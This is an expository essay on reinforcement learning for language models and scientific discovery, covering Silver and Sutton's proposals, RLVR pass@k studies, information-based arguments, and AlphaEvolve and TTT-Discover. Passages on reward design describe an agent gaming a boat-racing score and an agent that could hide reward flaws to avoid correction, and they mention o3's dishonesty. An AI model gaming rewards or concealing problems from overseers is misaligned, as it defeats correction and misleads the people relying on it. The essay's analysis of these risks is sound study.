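Silver and Sutton also imagine an agent that learned to reason from people in earlier eras. 1,000 years ago it might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and 300 years ago in Newton's. They say that moving past each way of thinking required hypotheses, experiments and observations, and that without these an agent becomes an echo chamber. This is broadly true of science as a whole, but Einstein didn't need new measurements to think of general relativity, only to confirm it.

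### Where practice is slow and success is unclear

Silver and Sutton use "experience" to describe both AlphaProof's hundred million proofs and a patient's heart rate after a change of treatment. A computer can generate the proofs, but someone has to measure the heart rate. Nearly all their examples of success come from games and other tasks that a computer can simulate, whereas the new drugs and materials they hope for depend on measurement.

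The fish-oil trial shows how much changes outside a game.

| | Chess | Formal proof | The fish-oil trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What follows from an action | The rules determine it | Lean computes it | Nobody knows until they measure it |
| Amount of practice | 44 million games in nine hours | About a hundred million proofs | 32 patients over several weeks |
| What counts as success | Checkmate | Lean accepts the proof | A longer time in the cold before an attack, which is only part of a patient's health |

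Silver and Sutton recognise this gap, writing that earlier RL agents never got from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Part of their solution is for the agent to learn a world model and plan with it. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, had already done this in games. It learned its own model of each game and played about as well as AlphaZero, so people don't always have to supply the rules. But MuZero could still play as many real games as it needed to correct its model.

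If the agent can't check its model often, searching harder can make things worse. Suppose a thousand treatments all work equally well, and a model estimates the benefit of each with a random, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the treatment that looks best will look 3.2 points better than it is. With ten treatments, the exaggeration is only 1.5 points. The search favors treatments whose benefit the model overestimates, and only a real trial will expose those errors.

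Slow rewards cause a different problem. Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years before it accounted for Mercury's orbit, and an agent rewarded only for such a success would have received nothing in that time. AlphaZero handles delay through its value estimate $v$, which gives it feedback on a position long before the game ends. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn similar estimates over much longer periods. But AlphaZero learned its estimates from millions of finished games, and there have been far fewer scientific revolutions to learn from.

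RL could still work in science where trials are fast and the measurement is close to what people want, since these conditions are much more like a game. Silver and Sutton mention cooling data centres, where sensors give continuous readings and reducing energy use is a sensible goal. They also regard the slowness of real trials as a possible safety benefit, since it may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. That slowness would also limit how fast the systems make discoveries.

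### Choosing what to reward

In chess, winning is the whole goal. For most other purposes, someone must decide which measurements to reward, and Silver and Sutton propose that the user guide this choice. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single reward. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for someone learning Spanish.

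The user would also give feedback along the way, which would adjust the reward. In symbols, let $x_t$ be the measurements at time $t$, $R_\phi$ the reward function with adjustable settings $\phi$, and $S$ the user's satisfaction with a policy $\mu$. The proposal is then roughly

$$\mu_\phi = \arg\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_t R_\phi(x_t)\Big], \qquad \phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; S(\mu_\phi)$$

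The agent finds the policy $\mu_\phi$ that earns the most reward, and the user's feedback moves $\phi$ towards rewards that produce a policy the user finds satisfying. This is appealing because a little human feedback could direct a lot of learning from measurements.

The weakness of reinforcement learning is that an agent can maximise a measurement without achieving the goal, as a student can pass a Spanish exam by memorising old papers without learning much Spanish. This can happen even in a simple game. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game and used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

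Combining several measurements makes them harder to exploit, but an agent that optimises strongly will look for whatever the combination leaves out. In science, an agent rewarded for predicting experimental results accurately could choose experiments with boring results. One that searched for strong materials in a simulator could find materials that only appear strong because of the simulator's errors.

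Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent were making too many paperclips, users would show concern and the reward function would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone exploits them. They concede that correcting rewards this way offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

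The reply works best when users can see that something has gone wrong. A runner soon notices that they aren't getting fitter, but someone with a new theory of Alzheimer's disease may not find out for years that it's false. Until then, a convincing explanation would satisfy the user as much as a correct one, and the agent would be rewarded equally for either. The top-level reward then depends on human judgement again, which restores some of the limit that grounded rewards were meant to remove.

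Correction also becomes harder as agents become more capable. An agent that plans far ahead can foresee that changing its reward function will reduce its reward as measured by the current one, which gives it a reason to hide the problem. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes worries more about future systems in which RL has a much more central and powerful role, as it would in Silver and Sutton's plan, than about the dishonesty of models like OpenAI's o3. The essay treats that dishonesty as a fairly minor training problem that companies can probably fix.

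### Two companies built on the idea

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company's aim, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reports that he had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026 without an established commercial product.

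The company's announcements since then have been about computing power and staff. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to provide its computing power. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September it gave six new recruits the title of cofounder, several of them from Google DeepMind. These announcements show that investors and good researchers take the idea seriously, but they don't test whether the methods behind AlphaZero work outside games.

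Sutton's company, Oak Lab, has a more specific theory about why they might not transfer easily. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed described their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world will therefore always be approximate and need constant updating. If they are right, no amount of practice in a simulator could prepare an agent for the world as completely as self-play prepared AlphaZero for chess.

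Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In 2024, before they had a company, he and his colleagues published tests of continual backpropagation, his method of adding random units. Networks trained this way could still learn new tasks after thousands of earlier ones, but remembering the earlier tasks is a separate problem.

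## How much reinforcement learning adds to a language model

AlphaZero started from random weights, so everything it learned about chess strategy came from its own games. A language model has already been trained on a large share of what people have written before reinforcement learning (RL) begins, which makes it much harder to tell what RL adds. RL turned base models into the reasoning models that solve olympiad problems and write software, but it could have done this either by teaching them new ways to reason or just by making them reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

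### One step of training

The usual method is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model using rewards from a checker. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16. For a programming problem, the checker runs each attempt through a set of tests. For a maths problem, it usually compares the final answer with one that people already know. In that case the answers are not new, though the model's ability to reach them might be.

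Each attempt $y_i$ at a problem $x$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In a popular version called GRPO, the size of the push depends on how an attempt did compared with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_w \log p_w(y_i \mid x)$$

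Here $w$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ for the step size. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A model can learn from its own output only if something selects among its attempts, and the checker does this.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every $A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model must therefore succeed occasionally before standard RLVR can improve it. This is the main reason to suspect that RLVR can't take a model far beyond its existing abilities.

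Developers often penalize the model being trained for moving away from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. Without this penalty, the model can learn to produce gibberish that happens to earn a reward.

### What a thousand attempts reveal

One way to find out whether a model could already do something is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

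$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If RL then raises its success rate to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, even though it could already solve the problem occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. They tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, and gave both versions of each model the same prompts. The RLVR versions did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by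 about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's success rate with one attempt while lowering it with many. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 1% of the time, and after RLVR it always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, while its pass@1,000 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Something similar happened during one of the training runs, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% and pass@256 steadily fell.

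Guessing explains little of the base model's success when it gets hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR model had one for 23 of 25. The pattern was also much the same in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

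The base model also gave the RLVR model's solutions as high a probability as its own more typical solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself, although this check covered only two problems.

Imitation did better than RLVR in one comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Imitation can therefore extend what a model can do when there is something better to imitate. It can't do this for the strongest model in existence, which is the case that matters for going beyond what anybody knows.

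One success in 1,000 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. People can search through the base model's attempts if they have a checker, but otherwise they need a model that is usually right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker during training so that the model can do without one later. Pass@k doesn't measure this benefit, because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct.

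### Longer training and more attempts

ProRL, a method that Nvidia researchers published in 2025, trains a model for much longer than usual and includes steps to keep its answers varied. For example, it periodically replaces the starting model in the KL penalty with the current one, so that the model can keep changing. The researchers reported that the trained model beat its starting model even on tasks where the starting model failed however many times it tried, but their graphs stopped at 256 attempts. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of around 1%.

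*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Some of its researchers had also worked on ProRL. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model got 96% of questions right with one attempt and the starting model got 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every question. On a leg-counting task, the trained model led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the starting model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024 attempts.

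Across about 3,400 questions, the later of two ProRL models solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but never solved 175 that the starting model did. Some of these differences must be luck, because each model got 8,000 attempts at each question, and a model that solves a question about once in 8,000 attempts can easily miss it. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, and the losses were more than three times as common.

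The gains were uneven. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle the earlier ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL's claim therefore seems to hold for some tasks but not in general.

The starting model in this comparison, also not a base model, had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through RL. The starting model therefore probably already had some of what RL can teach, which would make the measured contribution of RL too small.

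### How a model can learn while its reach shrinks

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 maths problems and tracked individual problems through training. Early on, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. It stopped being able to solve a larger number that the base model had solved, and that number grew as training continued.

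They attribute the fall in pass@256 to training on problems the model has already solved. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already writes most often. Most of the training went to problems like this. On two harder benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

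When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The GRPO formula gives zero when every attempt fails, so they used a version that lowers the probability of each failed attempt. This raises the probability of everything else the model might write, some of which may be right. A refinement of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 maths competition, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

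*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a 3-billion-parameter model. Training only on hard problems raised pass@128 on a set of olympiad problems from 68.8% to 69.9%, while training only on easy ones lowered it to 66.4%. As training on the hard problems continued, the model solved more and more problems that the base model had never solved, but it forgot easier ones, and its overall pass@128 fell.

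This may explain why the studies disagree. A base model has already learned a lot of mathematics from its training text, so reinforcement learning can make it forget a lot. It fails nearly every puzzle of an unfamiliar kind, so few losses can offset the gains in the total.

Nguyen and colleagues also have evidence that RLVR changes a model less than imitation does. They predicted each trained model's behaviour by extrapolating linearly from the effect of a tiny change in the starting model's weights. The predictions were nearly exact for four models trained with RLVR (KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13) but far off for two trained to imitate worked examples (12.7 and 17.9). If linear extrapolation predicts the effect of RLVR this well, RLVR has mostly strengthened or weakened features the model already had. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic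 by changing which outputs a model favours, without changing how the model internally represents its errors.

### Twenty steps in a row

Strengthening abilities a model already has can still greatly improve its results. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.1^{20}$, or $10^{-20}$, and even a trillion attempts would almost certainly fail. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

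Reinforcement learning on the whole problem couldn't achieve this, because the model would never earn a reward. It would have to practise the steps on easier problems. A one-step problem is easy to learn from, since a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 57% of the time.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four invented systems of algebra. In one of them, each element is three letters, and the model combines two elements by adding them letter by letter, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The researchers trained language models with up to 12 billion parameters on single operations only, then tested them on expressions that needed two to five operations.

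After training, models could solve 22.6% of the expressions that they had failed in all 128 attempts before it. Wang and colleagues count an expression as solved if the model's success rate is at least 12.5%, and the average on the newly solved expressions was about 60%. A model's accuracy on a whole expression closely followed the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Here too the gains came with losses, as several models got worse at single operations that they had been good at.

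Failing 128 times isn't very strong evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five steps, where a model that gets each step right 30% of the time gets all five right 0.24% of the time. The model would probably fail 128 attempts, but it would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. If it did, Yue and colleagues would have counted the problem as one the base model could already solve, so part of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow.

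The base model would not solve the twenty-step case in any realistic number of attempts. Byrnes still doesn't think that going from 10% to 95% on each step counts as a new path to a solution, because the base model already knew every step. This is a reasonable description of what the model could already do, but a poor test of whether the result is new. A proof can consist entirely of familiar steps and still prove a theorem that nobody has proved before. Finding such a proof would also count as learning by thinking in Lombrozo's sense.

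Whether the base model "could already" solve the problem also depends on how much help it gets. If it could find out after each step whether that step was right, it would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Proof checkers such as Lean give part of this help, since they can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

So RLVR can give a model new skills, and those skills could lead people to new facts. There is less evidence that it produces new concepts, which these studies weren't designed to detect. The closest evidence comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used families of artificial programming problems that need unfamiliar strategies and that the pretrained models had failed in many attempts. After a long period with almost no reward, the models trained with RL suddenly climbed to nearly perfect accuracy. They must have earned some reward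 during that period, perhaps from a success too rare to appear in the earlier attempts. But such a sudden jump looks more like learning a method than becoming steadily more reliable.

| Study | Size of models (parameters) | Most attempts per problem | Reach after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | about 1,000 | Narrower than before |
| Wu and colleagues, later ProRL model | 1.5 billion | 16,384 | 48 questions gained, 175 lost |
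| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 256 | Narrower with standard training, equal or wider when training concentrates on unsolved problems |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3 billion | 128 | Narrower with all problems, slightly wider on two of three tests with hard ones only |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 billion or fewer | 128 | 22.6% of unsolved expressions became solvable |

These open models are all small by current standards, and several date from 2024. AI companies train their best models with much more RL on a much wider range of problems, and they don't usually release the base versions, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. Although the studies are good evidence about how RLVR works, they are therefore weak evidence about how much it can add to a model.

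### Counting the bits

Another way to compare pretraining with RL is by how much information each gives the model. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a rough estimate. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. But some tokens are much more common than others, and the earlier text makes the next token fairly predictable, so for most of pretraining each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information.

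A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit of information, and only at the end of an attempt. Reasoning models often generate more than 10,000 tokens before they answer, so the reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent might generate a million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour or two, and still receive at most 1 bit. By these figures, a token of pretraining carries at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of reinforcement learning, and 3 million times as much when an attempt takes a million tokens.

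One bit per attempt is also the best case. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, the average falls to 0.011 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and an expected failure adds almost no information. Reinforcement learning is therefore least informative on the problems that would do the most to extend a model's abilities.

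Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either method. A reward that gives credit for partial success could carry more than one bit. Ord also points out that some bits are more useful than others, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task and the exact wording of a hasty website comment hardly matters.

Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits the range of things a model learns more than how well it learns each one. RL took programs far past human level at Go and at individual Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expects RL to produce models that are very good at what companies choose to train, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in early versions of GPT. The studies of pass@k can't show whether he is right, because they mostly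 test models on problems similar to those in training.

### Byrnes's case that imitation still does most of the work

In July 2026 Byrnes argued that language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation. Byrnes agreed that RLVR matters a great deal in practice, but compared it to an elephant next to Mount Everest. On estimates like Ord's, even if RLVR uses half the computing power in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

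Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write before they answer. RLVR normally rewards only the final answer, so it does not keep the reasoning readable. A model that had learned mostly from RL might therefore reason in what looks like random tokens. Current models' reasoning can be strange, but people can mostly follow it. AI companies still spend heavily on human text and worked examples, which suggests that the companies still need both.

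A commenter objected that readable reasoning is weak evidence, because mathematicians also describe new insights in ordinary words. Byrnes replied that if a teenager studied number theory for many years and became an expert, the expert would write notes that the teenager could not have understood, even the parts in plain English. Since people can read what models write after RLVR, Byrnes concludes that RLVR has changed the models much less than those years changed the student. Byrnes seems right about the size of the change, although a small change could still include an important idea.

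To put a number on the two contributions, Byrnes uses "bits of selection". If training raises the probability of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it contributes

$$\log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Suppose a model that writes random tokens has one chance in $10^{100}$ of completing some task. If imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, it contributes 322 bits. If RLVR then raises the chance to 90%, it adds about 10 bits. Imitation accounts for 97% of the bits, although a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time is useless for most purposes.

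RL contributes more bits in the twenty-step problem, but imitation still contributes far more than RL. Raising the chance of success from $10^{-20}$ to 36% takes 65 bits, more than six times as many as in Byrnes's example. Imitation's contribution also grows because, as Byrnes argues, a problem with more steps needs a longer solution, which is even less likely to come from random tokens.

This measure is flawed because it counts how improbable something was rather than how much it mattered. Most of the bits in a written proof go into making it grammatical text about mathematics. If a mathematician makes a discovery and writes it up in English, the English accounts for far more bits of selection than the idea, even though the idea matters more. The measure does show that RLVR depends on imitation, since a model that still wrote random tokens would produce no successes to reinforce.

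Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero is a better argument. Within days, AlphaZero learned through self-play what people had taken centuries to learn about Go, and went beyond it. Byrnes sees nothing comparable in RLVR so far, and says that when language models have produced new mathematics, mathematicians have generally been able to understand it with concepts they already had. This fits the idea that RLVR combines human concepts in new ways more than it creates new concepts.

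### Why a few bits can be enough

RL works puzzlingly well if it provides so little information. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first agreed with reasoning like Ord's, points out that RL can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which pretraining could not do. RL also works better than training the model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation gives feedback on every token.

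According to Millidge, the few bits that RL provides are useful because they measure whether the model completed the task, which is what developers want. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with the task, so the irrelevant signal obscures the useful part. The GRPO formula shows one way that RL avoids this. If all eight attempts begin with the same sentence, the pushes on that sentence cancel out, because the weights $A_i$ add up to zero. The remaining pushes move the model towards whatever the successful attempts did differently, such as checking a special case. Imitating the successful attempts would train the model on everything they contain, including the opening sentence.

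On this view, RL can teach a model only what lies a few bits away from what it already knows. It can't teach language from scratch, and it needs pretraining first so that some of the model's attempts succeed. Millidge and Byrnes therefore agree about most of the facts. They differ mainly in emphasis, since Millidge wants to explain why such a small change is so effective.

The few bits RL adds might also control the most important parts of a model. One of Byrnes's commenters noted that a complete RL algorithm fits in about 500 lines of code, so a general ability to reason may take very little information to specify. Knowing which pastry a certain bakery is known for also takes up space, but losing that fact would hardly affect the model. If RL mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, the number of bits it adds is a poor measure of how much ability it adds.

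Another commenter asked why companies would devote something like a fifth of their computing power to RL if it taught so little. One answer is that pretraining has diminishing returns. By a commonly used formula, ten times as much computing power removes only about 11% of the loss that pretraining could still remove, so after a very large pretraining run, an extra dollar may do more in RL. This doesn't contradict Byrnes, because it concerns the value of an extra dollar rather than the total contribution of each method.

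RL doesn't always provide so little information. AlphaZero also learns from its search, which gives a probability for every legal move. If the search raises one move's probability from 10% to 75% and scales the others down in proportion, the divergence between the old and new probabilities is about 1.7 bits. A single position can therefore provide more information than the reward for an entire answer in RLVR, and a game contains many positions.

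Standard RLVR has no such search to provide a target for each token. The low figures in Ord's estimate therefore apply to training that rewards only the final result, and they don't show that every form of RL on language models must learn so slowly. But AlphaZero's method can't be copied directly, because a language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves.

### Starting with rewards instead of text

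Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that pretraining on human text leaves a model in a local minimum, a state that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. For example, a model that sees "3 × 4 = 12" can lower its loss by memorising the answer. If it had to work the answer out to earn a reward, it might write "4 + 4 + 4 = 12" and learn a procedure that also works for other numbers.

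To show that models at the time lacked such procedures, they asked several to write simple programs in two deliberately strange programming languages, with the rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was about 12% in one language and 29% in the other, although the models could easily have written the same programs in Python. OpenAI's o1, the only one with extensive RL for reasoning, did much better than the rest at printing two-letter words in the harder language, but it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. These models are now about two years old, so the results illustrate the argument but are weak evidence of what current models can do.

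In their main experiment, Han and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of human games, which AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master couldn't do. On a small 9×9 Go board, they trained one agent by RL from scratch and another by imitating the top 100 human players and then using RL with a KL penalty. The agent trained from scratch won 66% of its games against the other when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict. It won every game against an agent that had only imitated people.

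A stricter penalty made the second agent weaker, which suggests that the penalty did much of the harm. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both agents could end up playing equally well. They argue that language models need the penalty to keep them from producing gibberish that earns reward. But Chen and colleagues trained their models without the penalty, and pass@256 still fell, so removing it isn't enough to stop RLVR from narrowing what a model can do.

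Training a language model with RL from the start runs into the same shortage of rewards, but a much worse one. A model that writes at random has about one chance in $10^{23}$ of producing a particular five-token answer if its vocabulary has 40,000 tokens, compared with a low but workable one in 100,000 if it has ten. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with artificial tasks in a tiny vocabulary and gradually making the tasks harder and the vocabulary larger. They would also keep the model's knowledge in a separate memory and give it only a little text at a time, to discourage it from relying on accidental patterns.

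The plan assumes that reasoning learned on artificial tasks will carry over to ordinary language, which the Go experiment doesn't test. A Go agent can also discover everything it needs by playing, but a model that began without human text would still have to learn subjects like chemistry and history, and reading is a much more efficient way to learn them than trial and error.

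## Generating and checking candidates on open problems

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts isn't much use for everyday work, but on a problem that nobody has solved, one success is enough if a checker can identify it. Some systems therefore run a trained model in a loop, where the model proposes solutions, a checker scores them, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind, built by Google DeepMind.

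### AlphaEvolve on a problem from 1955

In 1955 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed a problem about splitting the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size, $A$ and $B$. Subtracting each number in $B$ from each number in $A$ gives a list of differences, some of which may repeat. The aim is to choose the split so that the most common difference comes up as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice. The split {1, 4} and {2, 3} is better because no difference repeats.

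For large $n$, the lowest achievable count is about $cn$, and nobody knows the constant $c$ exactly. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues report in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) that before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians had shown that $c$ lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927.

Anyone who finds a better split lowers the upper bound. Rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 2, and let $f(x)$ be the share of numbers near $x$ that go into $A$, and $g(x) = 1 - f(x)$ the share that go into $B$. Then any $f$ that puts half of all the numbers into $A$ proves that

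$$c \le \max_t \int f(x)\,g(x+t)\,dx$$

where both functions are zero outside the range. Mixing the two sets evenly, with $f(x) = 1/2$ everywhere, proves only that $c$ is at most 0.5. The best human solution was a function with 51 steps. A computer can work out the bound for any such function very quickly, so the problem has an excellent checker.

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator (the checker). For Erdős's problem, a program can output a step function, and the evaluator can give higher scores for smaller bounds. The system puts some of the better programs from its store into a prompt, and a language model writes a changed version, which the evaluator runs and scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize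 Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs that rank near the top enter the store.

The search would get stuck if the store filled up with near-copies of the current best program. AlphaEvolve can therefore keep several separate populations, called islands, or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. Both methods preserve mediocre programs that may later lead to better ones.

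AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, using a function with 95 steps. This closed less than 0.2% of the gap between the upper and lower bounds, but the result was new. Google DeepMind (2025) tried the system on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, a new record.

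None of this changes the language model's weights. The system keeps what it learns about a problem in the store and passes it to the model only through the prompt, so without the store, the model would be no better at solving the problem than it was at the start. The loop also depends on people for its goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that the experts it studied spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

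### Training on a single problem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare a model with fixed weights to a student who keeps guessing at an assignment without learning from the guesses. Their method, TTT-Discover (TTT stands for test-time training), also keeps a store of solutions, but it uses reinforcement learning to update the model's weights while the model works on a single problem.

Ordinary RL raises the average reward, whereas a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises a quantity that depends mostly on the best attempts:

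$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the top rewards. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. GRPO, the usual method for reasoning models, gives them weights of −1.72, +0.49, +0.49 and +0.74, so it reinforces each ordinary solution about two-thirds as much as the best one. With $\beta = 50$, and leaving out a penalty for moving too far from the original model, TTT-Discover's weights are −1.00, −0.97, −0.97 and +2.95, so it reinforces only the best attempt.

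The method uses a formula much like the one in AlphaZero's search to choose which stored solution to start from. It ranks each solution by the best result it has led to, whereas AlphaZero uses the average.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 rounds of 512 attempts. Each problem cost about $500. On Erdős's problem, TTT-Discover found an asymmetric function with 600 steps. Its improvement over AlphaEvolve's bound was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement over the human bound.

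| Method | Language model | What carries over between attempts | Upper bound on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human solution | None | | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 | A store of programs | 0.380924 |
| Best of 25,600 separate attempts | gpt-oss-120b | Nothing | 0.380906 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | A store of solutions and the updated weights | 0.380876 |

25,600 separate attempts with no memory also beat AlphaEvolve, so the difference between AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover must come partly from the language model or the number of attempts. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same model and number of attempts, but TTT-Discover still has a store as well as changing weights.

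Learning made a much bigger difference in a contest to write fast code for graphics processors. On one type of chip, the best human program took 1,371 microseconds, the best of 25,600 separate attempts took 5,390, and TTT-Discover's program took 1,161. TTT-Discover set no record in another programming contest or on one of the mathematical inequalities.

Training a language model with RL on one problem may make it forget other things and narrow the range of solutions it tries. These weaknesses hardly matter here, because people can keep the solution and discard the new weights. But discarding the weights also means the training doesn't make the model any better at the next problem. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes reducing the compute needed by training only a small model that suggests strategies, while a larger, unchanged model writes the solutions.

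TTT-Discover needs a reward that rises gradually, as the bound on $c$ does. Most famous conjectures don't have one, because a proof with a gap may be worthless however close to complete it looks.

### The proofs of late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In the prompt, OpenAI told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was "open". A solution took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code.

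One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

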